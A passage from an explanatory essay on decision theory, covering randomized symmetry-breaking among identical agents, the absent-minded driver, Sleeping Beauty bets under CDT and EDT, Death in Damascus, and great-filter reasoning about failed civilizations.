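The agents also need to know roughly how many of them there are. If Platonia had written to 200 people but told each that there were twenty, their twenty-sided dice would have produced exactly one telegram only 0.04 per cent of the time.

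### Shared dice and substitutes for dice

The players' dice have to be independent. If all twenty relied on the same roll, they would all reply or all stay silent. Computer programs can end up sharing a roll without anyone noticing, because a random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) cites a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same random security keys.

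Fraigniaud and colleagues worked out when a group of machines that are identical except for their random sources can elect a leader. If every machine can read every message on a common board, the group can eventually elect one if and only if at least one machine has a random source to itself. Two machines that share a source read the same board and get the same random numbers, so they always act the same way.

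A weaker condition is enough for machines that send private messages over numbered channels. They can elect a leader, however the channels are numbered, if the sizes of the groups that share a source of randomness have no common divisor above 1. For example, if two machines share one source and three share another, the two can pair off with two of the three, and the remaining machine becomes the leader. If two share one source and four share another, two machines remain after pairing, and under some numberings they stay identical forever, so neither can be singled out as leader.

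Any known difference between the agents can replace chance. Machines with different names can pass the names around the ring and choose the machine with the highest one. Machines in a line that can tell left from right can use their distance from the left-hand end. *Leader election*, a chapter of the same lecture notes, describes a method that uses a clock. Each machine waits for a time proportional to its identification number before sending a message, and drops out if it receives one from another machine first. A clock without such numbers does not help identical machines that start together, because they would all send their messages at the same moment.

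If Platonia had numbered his letters from 1 to 20 and told the players so, the rule "number 1 replies" would guarantee a winner. But player 7 would have no chance, and she might regret agreeing to the rule once she saw her number. If all the players could instead see one roll of a twenty-sided die, and only the player whose number came up replied, somebody would always win and each player would have a 5 per cent chance. Players with different numbers therefore do better with a shared die than with separate dice, though a shared die is useless to players who have nothing else to tell them apart.

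Private information can also replace a die. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, describes a simple poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. A player should sometimes bluff with a losing card, and she can use the card itself to decide when, bluffing only if it falls within a certain range. Her opponent can't see the card, so her bluffs look random to him.

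One of Platonia's players could similarly reply only if her telephone number ended in 00 to 04. But she already knows her number. If it ends in 37, she can see that this rule excludes her, and she may prefer one that picks 35 to 39. If every player chose a rule that picked her own number, they would all reply. A die raises this problem only after it lands, because until then she doesn't know the result.

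### What stays correlated

Rolling separate dice removes the correlation between the players' acts, but their decisions to roll and the probabilities they choose are still correlated. Suppose a player in Platonia considers replying with probability 1/10. If the others stayed at 1/20, this would double her chance of winning, from 1.9 to 3.8 per cent. But if they reason as she does, they will also choose 1/10, and her chance will fall to 1.4 per cent. The argument for 1/20 therefore relies on the same inference as the argument for cooperating with a twin, and both arguments fail under CDT. Under CDT, a player should reply without rolling, as long as there is some chance that nobody else will reply.

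Even the players' acts are uncorrelated only for someone who knows the probability they share. An onlooker who doesn't know it should think the others more likely to reply after seeing one player reply, just as someone who sees the coin of unknown bias land heads should think heads more likely on the next toss.

Whether players should randomize depends on the payoffs. In Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma, the best shared policy is to cooperate with certainty, and he found that adding players doesn't change this. He left his readers to work out whether rolling dice would help in a version with a greater incentive to defect.

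In some such versions they do. Suppose two twins get $100 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gets $400 and the cooperator nothing. If each defects with probability d, each can expect

100(1 − d)² + 400d(1 − d) + d² = 100 + 200d − 299d².

Each twin's expected payoff is highest when d is 100/299, or about one third. She can then expect about $133, instead of the $100 she would get if both always cooperated. Randomizing helps because the twins earn $400 between them when they differ but only $200 when they both cooperate. In Hofstadter's game they earn $5 between them when they differ and $6 when they both cooperate, so they have no reason to randomize. If the twins in the $400 game wore different hats and could see the same coin toss, they could let the coin decide which hat defects, and each would average $200.

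### Abiding by the roll

A player in the Platonia dilemma who follows the die stays silent nineteen times out of twenty. Hofstadter reported that many people objected that a player who rolls badly has no chance of winning if she stays silent, so she might as well reply anyway.

Hofstadter answered that a person who ignores the die when she dislikes the result never really decided to abide by it, because her decision is what she does, whatever she told herself beforehand. For players who doubted their willpower, he imagined a button marked R, for "roll". Pressing it would roll a die and send the player's name or not, depending on the result, with no chance to reconsider. He thought superrational players could hold back from sending their names without it.

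Hofstadter is right that, as a policy, rolling a die and then replying regardless of the result is the same as simply replying, and if all twenty follow it, nobody wins. But the objector may have sincerely meant to abide by the die and then changed her mind, and denying that her earlier decision was genuine doesn't give her a reason to stay silent now.

She also has a lot to gain by replying if the other nineteen follow their dice, because it raises her chance of winning from zero to 37.7 per cent. Replying doesn't lower the chance that somebody wins. If she stays silent, there is a 37.7 per cent chance that exactly one of the others replies and wins. If she replies, none of the others can win, but she has the same chance of winning herself.

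The blog The Universe of Discourse describes a similar result in a game where a class wins only if exactly one student volunteers to lose. Each of n students volunteers with probability 1/n, except Vidkun, who never volunteers. The blogger expected this to hurt the other students, but he kept calculating that they lost nothing, and suspected an error. In a class of six, the class's chance of winning is 40.2 per cent whether or not Vidkun randomizes. But when he doesn't, his own chance of being among the winners rises from 33.5 to 40.2 per cent, and each of the others' falls only from 33.5 to 32.2 per cent, because five people share the loss.

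In Platonia's game, EDT gives a player who rolled badly no reason to abide by the roll, even though everyone else who rolled badly has the same motive to cheat and a second cheat would leave nobody with the money. Suppose she is certain that the others who rolled badly will do as she does, and that anyone who rolled well will reply. If she replies, all twenty do and she gets nothing, but she also gets nothing if she stays silent. The slightest chance that she would be the only one to reply therefore makes replying better.

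She would do better still to roll again. If everyone who rolled badly does the same, her chance of winning is 0.7 per cent, compared with zero if she accepts the first roll. If the second roll is bad too, she has the same reason to try a third. If all the players think this way, the chance of exactly one telegram falls from 37.7 per cent with one roll to 27.8 per cent with two and 3.5 per cent with five.

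The twins in the $400 game have a similar problem. A twin who rolls "cooperate" expects $67 from cooperating. If she thinks her twin would respond to that roll as she does, she expects only $1 from defecting, so under EDT she won't simply defect. But she expects $89 from rolling again. If both twins allow themselves a second roll, each expects about $119 at the outset instead of $133.

The R button prevents this by making the player choose before she knows her roll. If everyone presses the same button, R gives each player a 1.9 per cent chance of winning, while "reply" and "don't reply" give her none, so superrationality and EDT both recommend R. CDT still doesn't, because if m is the chance that nobody else replies, she wins with probability m by replying and only m/20 by pressing R. The button stops her from changing her mind later, but it doesn't settle whether she should treat her choice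 as evidence about what the others choose.

An updateless player doesn't need the button, because she will stay silent after a bad roll even though she knows she is giving up her only chance. Hofstadter's answer therefore doesn't need a machine, but the players must reason alike and keep judging whole policies even after a bad roll.

Zollman finds this difficulty in most cases where someone strictly prefers tossing a coin to choosing. Under standard decision theory, people toss coins only between options they value equally, so they can't regret the result. Someone who prefers the toss to either option will think herself worse off once the coin lands and will want to toss again. Zollman imagines a father who can go to his daughter's softball game or his son's concert, but not both. He tosses a coin to be fair, but the child who loses can reasonably ask for another toss.

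Zollman's strongest case for randomizing comes from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A philosophy professor driving home passes two identical barns and should turn after the second. Turning there is worth 3 to her, turning after the first is worth 0, and never turning is worth 1. She is so absent-minded that when she reaches a barn, she can't remember whether she has already passed one. She needs to act differently at the two barns, but any fixed rule makes her do the same thing at both, so her best fixed rule is never to turn. If she instead turns with probability 1/4 at each barn, the expected value is 9/8.

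When she reaches a barn, she calculates a 3/7 probability that it is the second, so turning at once is worth 9/7. Zollman concludes that she will abandon her plan. But the plan was worth 9/8 when she set out, and by her new odds it is also worth 9/7. Turning at once therefore gains her nothing if she holds fixed what she does at the other barn. Changing her plan looks better only if she assumes that she will act the same way at both barns. By the same odds, she would then want to turn with probability 5/8. If she did that at both barns, she would average only 0.84, less than if she never turned.

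At the end of the column, Hofstadter gave his readers a chance to show whether they would abide by a die roll. He announced the Luring Lottery, with a prize of $1 million divided by the number of entries. Anyone could enter any number of times by writing the number on a postcard. He later estimated that about 10,000 people had thought seriously about it. Each of them should have rolled a die with about 6,667 faces and sent a single entry only if a chosen face came up. The die needs fewer faces than there are players because a second entry only halves the prize rather than cancelling it. The prize would then have averaged nearly $520,000, even allowing for a 22 per cent chance that nobody entered.

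More than 2,000 postcards arrived. Fourteen people asked for a googolplex of entries, a number with too many digits to write out, so the prize was effectively zero. The 1,133 people who asked for one entry each would have reduced it to $883 by themselves. Many of them congratulated themselves on having cooperated, but Hofstadter didn't think they had, since at most one or two could have won the right to enter by rolling. A few readers wrote to say that they had rolled, lost and stayed out. Nobody knows how many others did the same, because staying out didn't require writing in.

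## Whether one of several copies can deviate alone

Zollman's example of the professor and the two barns is a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle that Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) used in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* to show how forgetfulness complicates decision theory. In the original, a driver plans her trip home before setting out. Leaving the highway at the first junction is worth 0 to her. Leaving at the second takes her home, which is worth 4. If she never leaves, she spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. Like the professor, she can't tell the two junctions apart or remember whether she has already passed one.

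The driver at one junction is in effect a copy of the driver at the other, with the same rule and the same information. The story has no predictor. As the wiki entry *absent minded driver dilemma* points out, her two choices are correlated only because of her poor memory.

Like the professor, the driver does best by randomizing. If she continues with probability p at each junction, she gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so her expected payoff is

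4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of her expected payoff is 4 − 6p, which is zero when p is 2/3. Her best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

On this plan she reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three out of every five junctions she reaches are first junctions. When she later finds herself at a junction, she therefore puts the chance that it is the first at 3/5. As at the barns, whether she should keep to her plan depends on what she assumes about her choice at the other junction.

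### Changing one choice or both

Suppose the driver holds fixed what she does at the other junction. If she leaves now, she gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. If she continues from the first junction, she will reach the second and follow her plan there, which is worth 2 on average. If she continues from the second, she gets 1. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so she has no reason to change her plan.

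Now suppose she assumes that any new probability will apply at both junctions. If she is at the first, the whole trip is still ahead of her. If she is at the second, only one choice remains, and it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. She therefore tries to maximize

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p).

The driver's expected payoff, calculated mid-trip, is highest when p, her probability of continuing, is 1/3. It is then 1.8, compared with 1.6 if she keeps to her plan, so she changes it. But a driver who continues only a third of the time averages 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 she would have averaged by keeping to the plan.

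She would not stay with 1/3 either. Under that policy she would rarely reach the second junction, so she should put the chance that this is the first at 3/4, and by the same method she would then prefer a p of 1/2. If she keeps revising, she settles at 4/9, the only policy she would not change by this method. That policy is worth about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any paradox. They held that the driver can determine only what she does at her current junction. They agreed that she will reason the same way at the other junction, but thought that she could coordinate the two choices only while planning. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended this approach to games with several players, and proved that every finite game has at least one solution that is stable against a deviation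 by a single copy.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) were not persuaded by their critics. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, they asked what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that changing her mind now is no evidence about what she will do later in identical circumstances. They found both ways of reasoning plausible but neither universally valid. The disagreement resembles the one between CDT and EDT over twins, since one side holds the driver's other choice fixed and the other lets it vary with her current one.

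Piccione and Rubinstein also proposed a test. At each junction, a program gives the driver a probability of continuing, then lets her switch, for the rest of the trip, to a program that uses a different probability. They thought that a driver whose program was rational should always refuse to switch. But suppose the original program uses 2/3 and the replacement uses 1/3. If she expects to refuse at the other junction, she values switching at 1.8 and refusing at 1.6.

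However, the offer changes the driver's problem by giving her a little of the memory she lacked. The replacement program stays in place, so what she does at the second junction can depend on what she did at the first. If she accepts the offer one time in four, she averages 1.375, which is better than the best plan without it. Accepting sometimes is therefore not irrational, although always accepting would average her only 1.

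### Counting a choice twice

A driver who changes both choices does badly because her calculation counts the second junction twice. This is easier to see if we multiply her formula by 5/3, the average number of junctions she reaches on a trip:

(4p − 3p²) + ⅔(4 − 3p).

The first term is the value of a whole trip, including her choice at the second junction. The second term counts the second junction again, because she might be there now. Leaving is the better choice at that junction, so the extra weight makes her too willing to leave.

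If she changes only one choice, each junction counts once. Continuing gains her 2 at the first junction and loses her 3 at the second. She reaches the second on two thirds of her trips, so her average loss there is also 2, which cancels the gain.

Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed a related oddity, which Piccione and Rubinstein discuss. In the bar the driver values her trip at 4/3, but when she reaches a junction she values it at 1.6, although she always knew that she would reach one. The higher figure is an average over junctions rather than trips, so trips that reach the second junction, which have an average payoff of 2, count twice.

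The Sleeping Beauty problem raises the same issue in a simpler form. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier awakening. Philosophers disagree about how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads. "Thirders" say one third, because only a third of awakenings follow heads. "Halfers" say one half, because she knew she would wake up and has learned nothing new.

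*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) considers a case in which Beauty must also choose between two options whenever she wakes. ("De se" beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is.) Left pays $5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays $2 if it landed tails. Always choosing Left earns her $2.50 on average, while always choosing Right earns $2.00, because she collects twice after tails.

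A thirder who follows EDT gets this wrong. She values Left at a third of $5, or $1.67. She thinks tails has probability two thirds, and that if she chooses Right now she will do so on both awakenings, so she values Right at two thirds of $4, or $2.67. She counts the second awakening twice, because it has already raised her confidence in tails and she then doubles the prize for it. A halfer who follows CDT doesn't count it at all, so she chooses wrongly if Left pays only $3, as the last column shows.

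| How Beauty values the options | If Left pays $5 | If Left pays $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff, judged before the toss | Left $2.50, Right $2.00 | Left $1.50, Right $2.00 |
| CDT and thirding | Left $1.67, Right $1.33 | Left $1.00, Right $1.33 |
| EDT and halving | Left $2.50, Right $2.00 | Left $1.50, Right $2.00 |
| EDT and thirding | Left $1.67, **Right $2.67** | Left $1.00, Right $2.67 |
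| CDT and halving | Left $2.50, Right $1.00 | **Left $1.50**, Right $1.00 |

The figures in bold belong to the two cases where Beauty chooses the worse policy.

### Pairing a decision theory with a belief

The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later developed this idea for agents who are unsure where or when they are choosing. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes the two pairings in a general form. The CDT agent assumes that only her present act changes, and she assigns each possible decision point a probability proportional to how often her policy leads there. The EDT agent assumes that her policy changes at every point she can't distinguish from this one, and she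 uses a generalized form of halving. Neither agent has a reason to deviate from a policy that is the best one to adopt in advance.

The first pairing is the one-copy calculation that kept the driver at 2/3. The second also keeps her there, for a different reason. Every trip includes at least one junction, so reaching a junction rules out no trip, and a halfer gives each complete trip the probability it had when she was in the bar. If she changes p at both junctions, she also changes the probability of each trip, so she is again maximizing 4p − 3p².

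The driver goes wrong if she combines halfer credences with CDT or thirder credences with EDT. Following the plan, a halfer puts the chance that she is at the first junction at 2/3. If she then changes only one choice, as CDT advises, continuing seems worth 1.67 and leaving 1.33, so she abandons the plan and drives on. A thirder who follows EDT might try to avoid the earlier mistake by letting her credence vary with p, her probability of continuing, since a driver who is more likely to continue is more likely to be at the second junction. She still settles on a p of about 0.53, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.28.

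Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that costs some halfers money. Applied to Sleeping Beauty, the bet wins her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails, and she is offered it each time she wakes. A halfer thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so she accepts if she considers only the present bet. After tails she wakes twice, accepts both times and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents on average. A halfer who follows EDT refuses, because she expects to make the same choice on both awakenings.

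### A defence of the pairing that counts twice

Thirders who follow EDT can also lose money through bets, and their loss can be certain. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives an example from Briggs. Before she goes to sleep, Beauty can accept a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can accept another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The first bet is favourable. A thirder who follows EDT also accepts the second, because she expects to win $12 in total with probability two thirds and lose $19 with probability one third. If the coin lands heads, she wins $17 and loses $19, and if it lands tails, she loses $14 and wins $12, so she loses $2 either way.

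The essay also considers an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose a hundred copies of a woman each check a mathematical claim with a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. She thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and 99 of the calculators give the right answer. A copy who sees "true" becomes 99 per cent confident in the claim. If she follows EDT and cares about all the copies' winnings, she also reasons that 99 copies win their bets if the claim is true, while only she loses if it is false. She would therefore risk up to $9,801 to win $1. Before looking at the calculator, she would have wanted every copy to risk no more than $99.

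*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* nevertheless defends combining EDT with beliefs like the thirder's. If Beauty can commit herself before the experiment, she will see that the two bets lose money together and commit to refusing the second. If she can't, then on waking she has good reason to think both that the coin landed tails and that her choice is correlated with another one. The essay argues that she should take both into account, and that it doesn't matter that the combination looked bad on Sunday, because she no longer has Sunday's information.

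The essay also objects to choosing beliefs to fit a decision theory, because neither a person's decision theory nor what she cares about has any bearing on how the coin landed. A person unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT would have to adjust her confidence in heads to reflect that uncertainty. She might have to adjust it again if she stopped caring what happened to her on other awakenings, since double counting causes trouble only if she cares about all of them.

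This is a good reply to the claim that the losses prove the thirder's beliefs false. It is a weaker defence of acting on those beliefs under EDT, because Beauty would pay beforehand to prevent herself from doing so. The essay accepts that it will not persuade people who favour updateless choice.

Halving doesn't protect a follower of EDT in every case either. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a variant in which she accepts bets that are sure to lose money whether she is a halfer or a thirder. The argument requires that her choice be evidence about what she would do in situations symmetric but not identical to hers, such as waking in a room of a different colour. Combining EDT with halving is therefore safest when her choice is correlated only with those of exact copies who have exactly the same information.

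### When all copies share one payoff

The driver's two selves want the same thing. Piccione and Rubinstein mention John Isbell's older interpretation, in which the forgetful decision-maker is an organization whose members have the same interests but act at different times and places. Tewolde and colleagues add the case of a program running on many devices that can't communicate with each other. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that, for agents like these, a change of act should be judged by its effect on the payoff expected at the outset, as in the driver's original calculation.

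If all the copies receive the same payoff and play interchangeable roles, no copy can gain by deviating alone from the best common policy. The economist Andrew McLennan published a result of this kind in 1998. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that the same holds for a policy that is only locally best, meaning that no small change made by all the copies together would improve it.

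The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that the copies' shared policy is locally best, but that one copy could still raise the shared payoff by switching to some other act alone. If all n copies become more likely to choose that act, each by a tiny amount ε, the chance that exactly one of them acts differently as a result is roughly nε, and in that case the payoff rises on average. The chance that two or more act differently is of the order of ε², which is too small to cancel the gain. The small common change would therefore raise the expected payoff, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was locally best.

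When all the copies raise p together, the slope of the shared payoff is the sum of the slopes for each copy raising it alone. These slopes are equal because the copies are interchangeable. The payoff changes along a straight line as one copy alone varies her probability. If the best p is between 0 and 1, the sum is zero, so each copy's slope is zero and no lone deviation, large or small, changes the payoff. If the best p is 0 or 1, a lone deviation may reduce the payoff but can't raise it.

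The blogger at The Universe of Discourse kept finding that the class lost nothing when one student, Vidkun, refused to volunteer. This was because the students' common probability of 1/n already maximized the class's chance of winning, so one student could volunteer or refuse without changing that chance.

The driver's case is slightly different because her two junctions are not interchangeable. Her individual slopes are 2 at the first and −2 at the second, and they cancel because she doesn't know which junction she is at. If she knew, she would continue at the first, leave at the second and get home every time.

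Randomizing is essential to the result, because copies who can't randomize can't make a small change. A driver without dice plans never to leave, because always leaving is worth 0. When she reaches a junction, she thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now seems worth 2 and continuing only 1. But if she is someone who leaves at junctions, she must be at the first one, where she should continue. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the paradox was strongest in this case, and saw no reason why a rational person must have access to dice.

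The one-copy test, which keeps the driver from abandoning a good plan, can also keep agents in a bad one. Suppose two copies get $10 each if both press A, $1 each if both press B, and nothing if they press different buttons. If both press B, a copy who switched alone would lose her dollar, so under CDT neither has a reason to switch. A follower of EDT who expects her copy to switch if she does will press A.

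Agents who can follow different policies may do better still. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa argued that a decision problem should never be described with two indistinguishable choices on the same path. He treated the driver as two agents, either of whom might come to the first junction. They average at most 4/3 if both use the same policy, but 2 if one always leaves and the other always continues. As Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out, the original driver can't achieve this, because she has no way to tell her two selves apart.

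### Why a lone deviation pays in the prisoner's dilemma

Twins in a prisoner's dilemma have the same policy, but each keeps her own winnings. If both are cooperating and one defects alone, she gains $2 and her twin loses $3, so it matters whether she can break the correlation. If they pooled their money, the defection would cost the pair $1, and neither would have a reason to try it.

The same conflict appears in the slope of the expected payoff. If Hofstadter's players share a probability p of cooperating, each can expect a payoff of 1 + 3p − p², which has a slope of 1 at p = 1. For either twin, that slope combines a loss of 2 from her own cooperation with a gain of 3 from the other's, so she would prefer to defect while the other cooperates.

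A follower of CDT could still cooperate if she was unsure which of the two choices she was making. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, develop this idea from Newcomb's problem. The predictor might simulate the agent, who can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she thinks there is an even chance that she is the simulation, then by CDT's standards taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both.

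Suppose the twin in Hofstadter's game decides by simulating the player and copying the simulation's choice. The player thinks she is equally likely to be the original or the simulation, and in either case she cares only about the original's winnings. Compared with mutual cooperation, defecting gains $2 if she is the original. If she is the simulation, her defection makes the twin defect, which loses the original $3. Defecting therefore loses 50 cents on average, so she cooperates.

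Cooper and colleagues extend this approach to imperfect copies, including a twin whose choice varies with the player's as if she had run three simulations of the player and usually done what most of them did. The approach requires the twin's probability of cooperating to change smoothly, or at least without jumps, as the player's own probability changes. If that probability jumps, in some cases no reasonable belief about being a simulation will lead a follower of CDT to the best policy.

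The approach also depends on what the simulation wants. If the simulation cares about the original's winnings, the dilemma becomes a game with one shared payoff, which removes the reason to defect. But a real twin wants her own $5. Even if the player thought she might be her twin, she would care about her own winnings in either case, so she would still gain $2 by defecting alone.

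## Deliberately acting unlike one's peers

A twin who tries to be different on purpose will still make the same choice as her twin. If she expects them both to cooperate and decides to defect instead, her twin will do the same, as Hofstadter argued. If she anticipates this and switches back, so will her twin. However many times they switch, they will stop at the same step. A rule for being different is available to everyone in the reference class, so a player who adopts it has evidence that the others are adopting it too.

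Exact copies who don't use chance cannot obey the rule "do what your twin doesn't do". Imperfect copies can sometimes obey it. Suppose two players would make the same choice with probability 0.9, which is a correlation of 0.8. If both reverse their first choices, they still match 90 per cent of the time. If only one does, they match 10 per cent of the time and the correlation becomes −0.8, so each player's choice is still just as strong evidence about the other's.

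If a player reverses her choice, the correlation disappears only if she thinks the other player has a 50% chance of reversing too. If r is the probability that their first choices match and s is the probability that the other player reverses, the correlation after she reverses is (2r − 1)(2s − 1). In estimating s, she has to consider that she thought of reversing, which is evidence that someone like her would too. If this leads her to put s at 0.9, and r is also 0.9, the correlation is still 0.64.

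She might try to change herself instead. Suppose each twin has a pill that would make her ruthless enough to defect. She is still her twin's copy when she decides whether to take it, so if she takes it, her twin probably does too. They then get $1 each, the same as if they had both defected without the pill. A pill that made each twin ruthless or gentle at random could make them act differently, but only by using chance to break the symmetry.

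Agents who change themselves also cannot alter what their old selves have already revealed. A reader of *Can you control the past* pointed out that followers of CDT who persuade themselves to adopt a new decision theory would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the prediction was made before they changed, even if the predictor foresaw the theory they would adopt.

The pill does help if the experimenter secretly offers it to only one twin. By taking it, she learns that her twin would have taken it too, but her twin has no pill. She can now defect with less reason to fear that her twin is defecting. This works because the experimenter put the twins in different situations, not because she wants to be different.

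### Death in Damascus

An agent who tries to outwit her predictor runs into the same regress. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew they were due to meet in Aleppo.

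Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, assign dollar values to the story. A traveller values her life at $1,000. She can stay in Damascus for nothing or pay $1 to go to Aleppo, and she survives only if she and Death end up in different cities. Death is a perfect predictor who chose his city yesterday and can't change it, so he is in effect a twin whose choice always matches hers.

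Under CDT, the traveller can't settle on either city. If she is 90 per cent sure that she will stay, she is also 90 per cent sure that Death is in Damascus, so staying seems worth $100 and leaving $899. But as she becomes more inclined to go to Aleppo, she begins to expect Death there, and staying looks better again. In a treatment based on Skyrms's model of deliberation, she ends up 50.05 per cent confident that she will stay. Both cities then look equally good, and she chooses by something like a mental coin toss. Death has predicted the result, so she dies wherever she goes, and about half the time she also pays a dollar to go to Aleppo. Under EDT, she stays in Damascus and keeps the dollar.

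Arif Ahmed added a possible way out in a 2014 paper. In his version, the journey is free and a merchant offers to toss a coin for the traveller for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land. Under EDT, each city is worth nothing and the toss is worth $499, so she should buy it. Under CDT, she should never buy it. Death is already in one of the cities, so at least one city must seem worth $500 or more. Ahmed presented this as a counterexample to CDT, and Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin.

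Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, defends the refusal. The traveller can't tell how her indecision will end, so Lu asks how Death could. Death might extrapolate from her past behaviour, but she has never been in this situation. He might simulate her deliberation, but he would only reach the same indecision. If he can't predict how she breaks the tie, her indecision is as good as the coin and costs nothing. A defender of the example can answer that whatever breaks the tie is also a process in her brain, so a complete enough simulation would include it. Soares and Levinstein call such a mental coin pseudo-random, because she can't see a pattern in it but Death can.

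In *Dicing with death*, a blog post named after Ahmed's paper, Schwarz shows how much depends on what Death can predict. With the traveller's life worth $1,000 and the toss costing $1, the average results seem at first to be these:

| What Death can predict | Traveller who follows CDT | Traveller who follows EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how she breaks a tie | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin | $500 | $0 |
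| Only how she breaks a tie | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

Ahmed's example is the third row. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there after all. If the traveller knows that Death foresees how she will break the tie, she is sure to die if she stays undecided, so any definite choice looks better. But once she leans towards one city, the other looks better, and once she is sure that she will buy the toss, going straight to a city looks just as safe and saves a dollar. It may therefore be that none of her options is permissible under CDT. Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. He imagines that the traveller has to give up her arms for the toss, and then it seems less obvious that she should take it.

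Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In the first, the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of shots by watching the kicker's movements. A gadget that randomizes the kicker's direction at the last moment is well worth the small scar it leaves, and CDT agrees, because the goalkeeper can no longer predict her shot from her movements. In the second, the goalkeeper has the same record but picks a side when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would now scar her without helping her, and that Death is like this second goalkeeper. The example is persuasive if we doubt that anyone could have such a record with his eyes closed. But if the record is genuine, kickers without the gadget miss 99 times in 100, while kickers with it score half the time. Lu accepts that followers of CDT would fare badly if Death's powers were real, but blames the situation rather than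 the theory.

Whether or not the coin is worth a dollar, it helps the traveller only because Death can't predict how it will land. Resolving to go where he doesn't expect her doesn't protect her, because he has predicted that too.

She could also accept that Death will find her and choose the best place to die. In another version by Soares and Levinstein, she can climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to speak with the gods, which makes the trip worth $500 to her after costs. If Death isn't there, the climb leaves her a dollar worse off than dying in either city. CDT rules out Olympus because, wherever Death is, both Aleppo and Damascus would be better for her. EDT and FDT recommend the climb.

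### Learning from civilizations that failed

A whole civilization might be in the traveller's position. Astronomers see no sign of other civilizations, although there seems to have been plenty of time and room for them, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, the economist Robin Hanson uses "great filter" to mean all the obstacles between dead matter and an expanding, visible civilization. Humanity has already passed some of them, but it may still face a late filter, which would destroy nearly all civilizations at about humanity's stage, before they spread.

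*Future Filter Fatalism* (Shulman 2012) compares this with Death in Damascus. If almost every civilization fails, civilizations almost never adopt a strategy that works. Humanity's adopting a strategy for avoiding the filter is therefore strong evidence that the strategy will fail, just as any plan the traveller adopts is probably one that Death has foreseen. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player uses her choice to predict what others do, whereas here humanity supposedly knows how the others fared and uses its choice as evidence of what they tried.

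This evidence could be strong. Suppose one civilization in a thousand survives. If one in ten adopts a certain strategy, the strategy can save at most one in a hundred of them, since otherwise more than one in a thousand would survive. A strategy can work half the time only if at most one civilization in 500 adopts it. Shulman concluded that humanity would have to think a strategy very good and also be very confident that it was highly unusual in adopting it. A bizarre fluke that made a strategy possible might make humanity unusual enough, but knowing about the filter doesn't. He added that a strategy might improve humanity's chances even if failure remained almost certain.

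In *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management*, Miller and Felton (2017) use similar reasoning to argue that humanity should lower its confidence particularly in strategies that are cheap, have few side effects and seem likely to work. These are the strategies that other civilizations, which have vanished, are most likely to have tried.

For example, suppose ten earlier civilizations all failed. One strategy looks 80 per cent likely to work, and it would save either every civilization that tried it or none. If it works, none of the ten can have tried it. If each had a 30 per cent chance of trying it, the chance that none did is about 3 per cent, so the estimate that the strategy works falls from 80 to about 10 per cent. An odder strategy looks only 40 per cent likely to work, but each of the ten had just a 1 per cent chance of trying it. Its estimate falls only to about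 38 per cent, so it is now the better choice.

Humanity can still use the low-resource strategy as well if it takes almost no effort and doesn't get in the way of the other. The regress also applies to this advice, because earlier civilizations could have looked at an empty sky and decided to avoid the obvious strategies. If many did, the odd strategies have failed too.

Another suggestion by Miller and Felton avoids this problem because it relies on a real difference between humanity's situation and that of its predecessors. As the universe ages, astronomers can learn things that no civilization could have learned earlier. If the universe hadn't expanded enough a billion years ago for a civilization like humanity to detect dark energy, then humanity should put extra effort into using what such discoveries reveal.

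### Choosing humanity's path at random

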